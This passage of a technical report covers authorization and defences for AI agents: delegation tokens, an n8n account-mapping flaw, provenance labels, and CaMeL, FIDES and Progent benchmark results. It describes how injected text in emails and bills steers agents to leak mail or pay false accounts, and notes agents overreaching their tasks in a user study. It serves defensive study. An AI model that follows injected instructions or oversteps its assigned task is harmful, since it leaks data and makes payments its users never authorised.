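- `act` within `act`: the analysis agent, adk-bot

The service that receives the token must base its decision on the subject and the current agent. Jones and colleagues class earlier agents as "informational only", so adk-bot's collaborator status would not have given the stranger any additional rights. But the rule also prevents a service from refusing a request because an earlier agent had been reading public issues, even though refusing would sometimes be a sensible precaution.

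To stop a chain from gaining rights, each new token's scope must also stay within the previous one:

S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ

where Sₖ is the scope of the token that the k-th agent holds. RFC 8693 leaves this to the authorization server.

The `act` field doesn't yet have one agreed use. In RFC 8693 it identifies the current agent, while in Raut's proposal it still identifies the agent that obtained the original access token, and a separate field identifies the current one. A service that confused the two uses could check the wrong agent's rights. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent delegation relationships across token types.

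A service that reads a nested list also has to trust the server that issued the latest token, since that server could have altered or omitted earlier entries. One draft submitted to the IETF would have each agent sign its own step. Another would add signed receipts showing which issuer recorded each agent, so that a service could verify the history itself.

### A valid token for the wrong person

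Token exchange can attach a request to the wrong account. In June 2026, the workflow automation platform n8n fixed such a flaw, CVE-2026-59208, in its implementation of RFC 8693. The feature lets users skip a second login when another company builds n8n into its product. That company signs a short-lived token for its user, and n8n verifies the signature and finds the matching local account.

According to The Hacker News, n8n matched accounts on `sub` alone and ignored `iss`. But a subject value is guaranteed to be unique only within the issuer that created it. Suppose two partner companies, A and B, both number their users from 1:

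- n8n's key for both users: 1042
- Correct keys: (A, 1042) and (B, 1042)

User 1042 at A could log in as user 1042 at B without a password. GitLab's security advisory *n8n* (2026) explains that n8n mapped both subjects to the same local account. Unlike the outsider at ServiceNow, who had to forge an identity, this user had a genuine token, and n8n looked up the wrong account.

CVE Program's *n8n* (2026) lists the fixed versions as 2.27.4 and 2.28.1. The fix came out on 24 June, but the public record didn't appear until 9 July, and The Hacker News found no mention of the fix in either version's release notes. Companies that use release notes to decide on updates could easily have missed it.

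Few installations were exposed, because the feature was a preview for enterprise customers and the flaw affected only those that trusted at least two issuers. An attacker also needed a token whose subject matched the victim's, and it is unclear from the public record whether an ordinary user could get one. The US government's entry for the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-59208 Detail* (2026), lists GitHub's severity score of 7.6 out of 10. The Hacker News reports a second score of 6.8, on an older version of the scale, and no known exploitation by mid-July.

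Adding the issuer to the key may not be enough, because one issuer may serve many customer organizations, known as tenants (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*). The key then needs the issuer, tenant and subject. Otherwise, employee 1042 at one customer could be mistaken for employee 1042 at another.

Transaction tokens have a similar weak point. Their `iss` field is optional because they are valid only inside one company, where each subject must be unique. The issuing server must therefore translate every outside identity into an internal one. If it repeated n8n's mistake, each later service would receive a correctly signed token naming the wrong person, and checking that person's rights would not reveal the error.

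### The check at the invoice service

In the supplier's original run, the database looked only at the workflow's credential. With a delegation token, the end of the run changes:

1. The model extracts the request, as before. It never handles the token.
2. Ordinary code attaches the token it obtained for this requester.
3. The invoice service verifies the token's signature, audience and expiry time.
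4. The service looks up whether the clerk may read Alder's invoices and whether the billing agent may read them, and compares the request with the token's scope.
5. It returns the invoice or refuses.

Step four applies the intersection rule, with the token's scope standing in for the task:

allowed = R(clerk) ∩ W(agent) ∩ scope.

This check has to come after the model's output, because the invoice the agent will request isn't known until then. A check at the start of the run could only confirm that the clerk may use the agent. Putting the later check in the invoice service also covers every route to the data, including ones programmers add later, whereas Meta's address comparison failed in one code path.

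The check is more reliable when the model can't access the token. In June 2026, Songbo Bu argued on an IETF mailing list for treating the component that uses credentials separately from the one that plans in natural language. An injection might disrupt the planner, but the credential component would still have a narrower policy to enforce.

A delegation token does not determine what the clerk may see. Tulshibagwale and colleagues specify how a service must validate a transaction token, but not how it should decide whether to allow the requested action. McGuinness likewise leaves each organization to decide whether a given agent may act for a given person. The supplier still has to record which clerks handle which customers, because the clerk's identity is useless to the invoice service without a rule that covers her.

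Scopes are also still coarse, since "read invoices" covers every customer. A transaction token can be more specific. In the draft's example, the token for a share purchase contains the action, the company and the quantity, and later services cannot change these details unnoticed. The supplier's token could similarly include "customer: Alder, month: July".

The signature protects these details from later changes but doesn't make them correct. If the model read a hostile message and chose the wrong customer before the server issued the token, the token would name the wrong customer and still have a valid signature. The details should come from somewhere the message can't influence, such as a menu in which the clerk selects Alder. If the model must supply them, the lookup in step four at least keeps the result within the clerk's rights.

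### Who asked and who executed

An audit record based on these tokens can show who asked for the finance director's email, which Google's log for her flow could not. The table shows what the supplier would need to record if the clerk and an anonymous sender both asked for Alder's invoice.

| Question | Clerk's request | Anonymous email |
|---|---|---|
| What started the run? | Her message, with its ID and time | The email, with its ID and time |
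| Who asked, and how does the company know? | The clerk, from her company login | Unknown, with the claimed address recorded as a claim |
| Which software acted? | The billing agent, after any earlier agents in the chain | The public support agent |
| What did it try to do? | Read Alder's July invoice | Read Alder's July invoice |
| What was the decision, and why? | Allowed, because she handles Alder's account | Refused, because the token was for another service |
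| What left, and to whom? | The invoice, to the clerk | A link to the customer portal, to the claimed address |

The identity provider, the agent and the invoice service each hold part of this information. Transaction tokens connect the parts through a field called `txn`, which holds a unique number for the whole transaction. If every service logs this number, an investigator can follow one request from the incoming message to the data. A service can also refuse a number it has already seen, which stops a thief from reusing a stolen token there. Tulshibagwale and colleagues admit that this isn't always feasible, for example when several copies of a service don't share their records.

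Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit systems often record isolated events, whereas an agent's record has to link intent, delegation, authorization and execution. Intent is the hardest of these to record. The clerk's message is evidence of what she wanted, but the model's summary of it is only an interpretation, so the record should include the message or a reference to it.

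A second n8n flaw shows what happens without such a record. GitLab describes how an attacker could run someone else's workflow with the owner's stored credentials, choose the inputs and read the results. This is close to what Noma calls workflow identity hijacking. The runs appeared under the owner's account, so an investigator who trusted the log would have questioned the owner instead of the attacker.

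### The state of the standards

The supplier could build most of this today within its own systems, because RFC 8693 is a published standard. The newer work is mostly about connecting different organizations and describing agents more precisely.

Parecki and colleagues cover the case where the agent needs data from another company's application. The clerk signs in with OpenID Connect or SAML, two login standards, through her employer's identity provider, which the other application already trusts for logins. The identity provider exchanges proof of her login for a signed grant addressed to the other application's authorization server. That server applies its own policy and either issues an access token or refuses. The clerk doesn't have to approve each connection on a separate screen, which shifts some control from her to her employer. Two of the draft's three authors work for Okta and Ping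 Identity, which sell identity providers.

Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, instead made the user's consent central. The user would approve a named agent, which would have to authenticate itself before receiving a token. The IETF now lists the draft as inactive.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines OAuth with the work of WIMSE, an IETF group that deals with the identities of programs, rather than proposing a new protocol. The draft has since become a WIMSE document.

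Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. A draft carries more weight once a working group adopts it, but it can still change or be abandoned.

| Document | Latest date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, RFC 8693 | Published | Proposed standard |
| Tulshibagwale and colleagues, transaction tokens | 30 July 2026 | Working group agrees, with submission for approval planned for December 2026 |
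| Parecki and colleagues, access across applications | 21 May 2026 | Working group draft |
| Kasselman and colleagues, agent authentication | 6 July 2026 | Adopted by WIMSE and replaced by a group draft by 9 September |
| Raut, transaction tokens for agents | 22 May 2026 | Individual draft, not adopted |
| Dissanayaka and Senarath, user consent for agents | 25 August 2025 | Expired on 26 February 2026 |

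IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) records George Fletcher, a co-author of the transaction token draft, telling the OAuth group on 1 June that 32 drafts on agents and delegation had appeared in six months. He had used Claude to find and sort them, and said there were more than he could process. He thought agents need a richer mechanism than the `sub` and `act` fields, and that auditing is a gap.

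Others at the meeting were less sure where to begin. Bjorn Hjelm said he was seeing solutions before people had agreed on the problem. Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, argued that OAuth lacks the right foundation for what agents need and described an alternative called AAuth, which had three deployments. Pieter Kasselman distinguished short-term repairs from replacing infrastructure, which could take nearly a decade. Two days later, the WIMSE group proposed leaving delegated authorization to OAuth, though IETF notes (2026) refer to a "Maze of OAuth specs". The IETF's *WG Review*, a proposed new charter for the OAuth group, now mentions automated agents acting for users.

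NIST was at an even earlier stage and was still gathering public comments in February 2026. Cloud providers already offer some of the parts. For example, Copilot Studio can use the signed-in person's credentials, and Google has a preview of agent identities that work without stored keys. A company that combines such products still has to make sure that the identities of both the requester and the agent reach the service that holds the data.

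The supplier shouldn't wait for all these drafts. Its main problem is that its database treats every request alike, which it can fix with the existing standard and a list of who may see which invoices. The unfinished standards matter more when an agent works across several companies, or when a long chain of agents has to prove its own history.

### Requests that don't fit the token

A scheduled job has no requester. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let such a job act under its own identity or impersonate a user it selects. The first option is safer. If a nightly report runs as the finance director because she set it up, the token names someone who may not know it is running and gives the job her access. The company can instead give the job an account that reads only what the report needs, and record her as the job's owner so that investigators know whom to ask. A scheduled job's input can still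 be untrustworthy. A nightly job that summarizes the day's emails reads strangers' text, just as the billing agent does.

Content from many people is harder to represent in a delegation token, which has one subject. Its `act` fields list the agents that handled the request, not the people whose words they read. Suppose the clerk asks for a summary of an email thread with a customer and a delivery firm. The token names the clerk, which is right for deciding which emails the agent may read but doesn't help decide whether a sentence from the delivery firm should influence what the agent does next. As at Salesforce, naming all three as requesters would block work the clerk is entitled to have done.

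Many older systems accept only one key and cannot read delegation tokens. A company can put a gateway in front of such a system to hold the key, which still grants broad access. The gateway verifies the token and checks the requester's rights before using the key. This protects the data only if nobody can reach the old system another way. Someone also has to keep the gateway's copy of the access rules accurate. Since the old system's log will show the same key for every request, the gateway must keep the audit record.

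A genuine user or her agent can also be misled. An invoice she wants summarized may contain a hidden payment request, as in the earlier example, but the payment service will reject that request if the agent's token permits only reading. Narrow scopes therefore keep many injections from succeeding, provided the software requests a new token for each task instead of one that covers everything she might do that day.

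For riskier actions, a draft submitted to the IETF would let a service require approval of a single operation. The authorization server would get the approval from the user or someone else with authority, then issue a transaction token as evidence. For a payment, the person approving should see the amount and account number as the payment service received them, because the agent's description could repeat claims from the injected text.

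Even this may fail when the clerk wants a payment made. Suppose she asks the agent to pay the month's bills, and a stranger has put a false account number into one of them. She is allowed to make payments, the agent is allowed to make them for her, and the token's scope covers them. If the supplier's name looks familiar, she'll probably approve the payment. The token correctly identifies her as the requester, but it has no field for the stranger who supplied the account number.

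## Limiting actions by where the input came from

A provenance label records where a piece of data came from. Software attaches the label when the data enters the system and copies it to anything derived from that data. The clerk's token did not record where the account number came from. With a label, the software can check both the number's source and the person who asked before making the payment.

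### When reading costs a run its rights

One way to use such labels comes from operating systems. Under the low-water-mark rule, a program's trust level falls to that of the least trusted data it has read. FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, has a module that enforces this rule. A program normally starts at a high level, but once it reads lower-level data, it can no longer modify higher-level data. FreeBSD's *The MAC LOMAC Module* describes the policy as almost identical to another policy, Biba, except that a program's label can change while it runs.

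The same rule can apply to an agent. If a run has read n items with trust levels t₁ to tₙ, its own level is

min(t₁, …, tₙ).

The supplier's billing run could start with permission to read invoices and change customer records. After opening a stranger's email, it could take only actions its builder considers harmless, such as looking up a public price. The system doesn't have to recognize an injection, because any email from a stranger would reduce the run's permissions, whether it contained a polite question or a hostile instruction.

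The rule severely limits an agent whose first step is to read a stranger's email, since the agent loses its rights before it has done any work. Stored text also needs a label showing where it came from. If the billing agent saved an unlabeled summary of the email, a later run would treat the summary as trusted and could carry out the stranger's harmful instructions, as happened at Salesforce.

### Labels for trust and for readers

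In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) put two labels on each piece of data. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. Anything made from several pieces of data is untrusted if any piece is, and only people who may read every piece may read the result.

Suppose the outsider from the support example has written to the finance director, whose latest email came from the chief executive.

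| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's request | Untrusted | Outsider, director |
| Director's latest email | Trusted | Director, chief executive |
| Public price list | Trusted | Everyone |
| Reply based on the request and the price list | Untrusted | Outsider, director |
| Reply based on the request and the latest email | Untrusted | Director |

The last row comes from the intersection

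{outsider, director} ∩ {director, chief executive} = {director}.

Code can test two things before each call to a tool. The trusted-action test allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. The permitted-reader test allows a message to leave only if

recipients ⊆ permitted readers.

The outsider is a permitted reader of the price list but not of the director's email. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, so nobody has to label each email by hand.

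### CaMeL, FIDES and Progent

Several research systems use provenance or narrow permissions to limit what an injection can do. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
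2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a second, "quarantined" model extracts it. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call.

A hostile email can make the quarantined model return the wrong date, but it can't add a step to the plan. The tags are meant to catch values that can do damage without changing any step, such as a false recipient.

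CaMeL has trouble with tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds. FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time instead:

1. A tool returns data with labels.
2. If the data would lower the conversation's trust level, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it.
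4. If the planning model opens the variable, the conversation takes on the variable's label, as under the low-water-mark rule.
5. Code checks the labels before each tool call.

For example, a user may ask an agent to summarize her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarize them and sends the summary without seeing the text of either. A malicious email could still corrupt the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient.

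The FIDES design can also limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. A single such answer is unlikely to carry an injection, but many together can reveal a lot. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted FIDES for agents that operate a computer through its screen and capped the number of steps, because the planning model could otherwise have reconstructed all the data hidden from it. An observer may also learn something from the agent's choice of actions. FIDES doesn't track that kind of leak, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers a formal method that does.

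Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, restricts tool calls without tracking data. A model reads the user's task and writes rules for it, for instance that the agent may send Slack messages only to Alice. Code blocks every call that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules, and a solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares them with the old ones. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

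A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval, so even if an injection causes the model to propose a new permission, someone or something else has to grant it.

### Results with and without the defences

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. The attacker hides instructions in emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. *AutoDojo* (2026) retested several defences in three of the four settings.

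| Test and agent model | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoDojo*, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 50.4% | 63.2% |
| | Progent | 1.5% | 57.9% |
| | CaMeL | 0.3% | 28.1% |
| *AutoDojo*, GPT-5.4-mini | None | 6.9% | 77.2% |
| | CaMeL | 1.8% | 52.6% |
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | None | 152 attacks | 84% |
| | Labels and checks, without hidden variables | 0 | 42% |
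| | FIDES | 0 | 50% |
| Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o | None | 39.9% | Baseline |
| | Progent | 1.0% | About the same |

The completion rates for Costa and colleagues are simple averages over the four settings. Their attack counts leave out cases the benchmark wrongly scored as successes.

Other recent tests show the same trade-off. In *Kairos* (2026), with two of the three agent models tested, CaMeL let through 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of attacks and completed 38 to 40 per cent of tasks, while Progent let through 5.4 to 11.5 per cent and completed 78 to 82 per cent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 tasks, while 24 succeeded against Progent, which completed 59. Both papers promote their own defences, which creates an incentive to find weaknesses in these two. Still, their results make it hard to accept the claim in *Open Challenges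 in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL maintains comparable task performance.

The loss in completed tasks may shrink as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, predicts this because CaMeL depends on its model's ability to plan and write code. In the AutoDojo results, CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about two thirds as many with GPT-5.4-mini, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

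Some newer models also resist the benchmark's attacks without any defence. AutoDojo's standard attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3 per cent of trials. Defences are still needed, because attackers can keep trying new wording. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 272,000 attacks in which at least some succeeded against each of 13 leading models.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES. PRUDENTIA tells the planning model which labels and policies apply, so that the model can look for a permitted route before an action is refused. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With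 o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests overstated the drawbacks of such defences by comparing a defended agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that in practice would need constant supervision. This is a fair point about an assistant whose user is at her desk, but it applies less to a support workflow that runs at night, because a task that needs approval has to wait until morning.

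The defences also work better against false instructions than against false facts. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that planted false data succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time with no defence, 22.2 per cent with Progent and 23.1 per cent with CaMeL. The false account number on the clerk's bill is a similar danger. FIDES can require a payment's account number to come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text in its description. The supplier could then take account numbers only from its own list of approved payees.

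### The Rule of Two and separate senders

A company can get some of this protection without building a label system. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which Microsoft recommended for agents on GitHub, lets an agent have at most two of these in one session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

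In Meta's example, an attacker tells an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. Removing any one property stops the attack, much as any of the three possible changes would in Noma's GitHub workflow. A support desk would usually do best to remove access to private data, because the assistant could still answer the public's questions about prices and opening hours.

An agent's properties can also change during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first uses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses external communication before it gains that access. Text it read online may still mislead it, but it can no longer send out what it finds in those systems.

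The rule is easy to apply but coarse, since one invoice and an entire mailbox both count as private data. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't deal with excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes.

Separating reading from sending is a related idea. One agent reads strangers' messages but can't send anything, and a separate program does the sending. GitHub's separate write job keeps credentials away from the agent in this way, but it posts text that the agent has written, so private text can cross with it. To protect data as well, the builder has to restrict what the reading agent can pass on. If it can only choose one of eight standard answers, each email conveys at most

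log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

The sending program then posts the fixed text, which can't contain the director's email. The reading agent may choose the wrong answer, and someone has to handle every question the eight answers don't cover.

### What an approver has to see

Most of these designs send difficult cases to a person, but people approve many actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3 per cent of these overreaching actions.

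A second group could write rules in advance, but 60 per cent of the unrequested actions still went through. They chose "ask me" for 81.4 per cent of their rules and then usually said yes when the agent asked. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment.

Many of the actions looked helpful. Of the people who approved every action, 88 per cent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and 35 per cent let it read private messages that the task didn't require. Nobody's real money or mail was at stake, and people may be more careful with their own. But a session took about 11 minutes, too short to show how people behave after months of prompts.

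Evidence from real use suggests that human review gets worse with long exposure to approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. The reports don't show how often approval fails, because people don't file reports when it works. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) studied software practitioners and found that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. Software therefore shouldn't treat a long series of approvals as a reason to stop asking for them.

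The prompts themselves are often poor. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, and that some only ask whether to allow the action. The finance director couldn't judge a reply to a customer from a prompt like that. She would need to see

- who asked, and whether the company has verified that person's identity
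- the exact text that would leave
- who would receive it, and where that address came from
- which emails or files the text draws on, and who may read them.

The software should fill in these details from its own records and labels, not from the agent's description. Kolluri and colleagues likewise want prompts to show labels and where the data came from, since an attacker can't alter the labels. Someone other than the requester also has to give the approval. The failure at ServiceNow was that the requester could give it.

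Asking users for approval less often also helps. PRUDENTIA can ask a user to endorse a piece of text once instead of approving each action it leads to. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user reads and approves the list, and the agent does all ten. Kolluri and colleagues don't offer this one-time approval for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6 per cent of rule changes expanded the agent's permissions and so needed approval. The attack success rate was 1.0 per cent when all of these expansions were approved automatically, and it fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion.

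### The finance director's email under each design

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all assume that the user's request is legitimate. Shi and colleagues state that the user's query is always benign, and Kolluri and colleagues also treat the user as trusted. This assumption makes sense for a personal assistant, but at a public support address the person making the request is a stranger. The AgentDojo results therefore don't show how well these systems would protect the finance director's flow.

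Suppose the outsider asks for the director's latest email, and the builder passes his message to CaMeL as the user's request. The planning model writes a program that fetches the email and sends it to the outsider. He doesn't need untrusted text to change the plan, because the model wrote it to carry out his request.

The result can be the same even if the builder treats the message as untrusted data and gives the agent a standing instruction to answer customers' questions from the mailbox. The agent's plan is then to read the question, search the mailbox, write an answer and send it. The outsider doesn't need to change any of these steps, because his question only supplies the search term.

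Progent has a similar problem. The model that writes the rules would read the outsider's request and probably allow the two calls it needs, one to fetch the email and one to reply, so the stranger would in effect set his own permissions. The company can add fixed rules that override the generated ones, such as one that blocks the mailbox for all outside requests. But Progent's rules cover tools and their arguments and don't track where a message's contents came from, so they can't easily allow a reply about prices and forbid one that quotes the director's mail.

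FIDES has the right labels but can still release the email. In the policies Kolluri and colleagues tested, a message can be sent if it passes either the trusted-action test or the permitted-reader test. The trusted-action test lets a user choose to share her own confidential mail. If the builder labels the outsider's request as a trusted user message, the default for user messages in FIDES, the outsider can share that mail too.

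The permitted-reader test blocks the outsider if it applies to every outgoing message, with no exception for trusted requests. He is not one of the email's permitted readers, and the result does not depend on his wording or on how the model classifies it.

| Design | The outsider asks for the director's email | A customer asks for a price |
|---|---|---|
| Low-water-mark rule, with no sending after untrusted text | Blocked | Blocked |
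| CaMeL's fixed plan, without a reader policy | Released | Answered |
| FIDES with the tested policies, request labelled as trusted | Released | Answered |
| Progent with rules generated from the request | Probably released | Answered |
| Rule of Two, with private data removed | Blocked | Answered |
| Human approval of each reply | Depends on the approver | Answered after a delay |
| Permitted-reader test on every reply | Blocked | Answered |

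CaMeL would belong in the last row if its builder added such a policy, because its tags already record permitted readers. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a similar approach for private records. The company registers each sensitive record and lists who may receive it, and code outside the model tracks which records the agent has used. A summary of two records may go only to someone who may receive both. But a model makes the final decision on whether the outgoing text reveals a protected record, so this design is less predictable than simply comparing lists.

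The permitted-reader test also handles some cases that a check on the sender's domain missed. An intern at the company isn't one of the email's permitted readers, so he gets nothing. If someone forges the director's address, the reply goes to the real director. The test would have stopped the agent in Noma's GitHub experiment from posting a private file in a public comment, because anyone can read such a comment. It would also stop the agent from posting the file in reply to an honest employee's public question.

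Comparing readers doesn't replace checking the requester. Resetting a password or changing a supplier's bank details may reveal nothing, so there are no readers to compare. For such actions, the company still has to establish who is asking and what that person may request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

Costa and colleagues describe another label, which lists everyone who may have written part of the data. When the agent combines two texts, it combines their lists of writers. A company could then apply the rule considered for Google's fixing agent, which allows an action only if everyone who influenced it has the right to request it. This would stop the clerk's agent from paying an account number that a stranger had supplied, but it would also block payment of an honest supplier's emailed bill unless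 the account number came from the approved list.

### Lost tasks, written policies and spreading labels

Many of the tasks FIDES fails are ones it is meant to refuse. About 44 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5 per cent of its office tasks. Several of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks the payment because the file is untrusted. The user wanted those instructions followed, but her landlord's genuine notice of a rent increase gets the same label as a fraudster's. For the payment to go through, someone has to endorse the file or the company has to authenticate its source.

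*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Still, in a test reported in *Bounded Agents*, no attacks succeeded against Progent with hand-written policies, and under attack the agent completed 59.7 per cent of banking tasks and 88.5 per cent of office tasks. But those policies covered a small, fixed set of tools, whereas a company's tools and staff keep changing.

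Reader lists are easier to get when a system already records them, as email and file-sharing systems do. A database that the workflow opens with a single key may have no record of who can see each row. The supplier would have to list which invoices belong to which customer before it could label them, and it needs the same list to check a requester's rights.

The labels can also spread until they are useless, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls "label explosion". Suppose the director's agent reads 30 emails, each between her and a different customer. Only the director may read a summary of them, which is correct because no customer should learn about the others. But if the agent then answers a question about prices in the same conversation, the answer gets the same label even though it contains nothing from the emails.

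Starting a new run for each request avoids much of this. Hiding data in variables, as FIDES does, keeps labels from spreading to the whole conversation. Other researchers are trying to determine which inputs actually influenced an answer. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, a system that tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. Narrower labels would block fewer tasks, but any influence the software missed would become a leak.

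Some restrictions on information have to be loosened deliberately. If the director asks for last year's total sales, the agent adds up confidential invoices, and the total inherits their restrictions. She may want to publish the total, but the software can't determine from any label whether she should.
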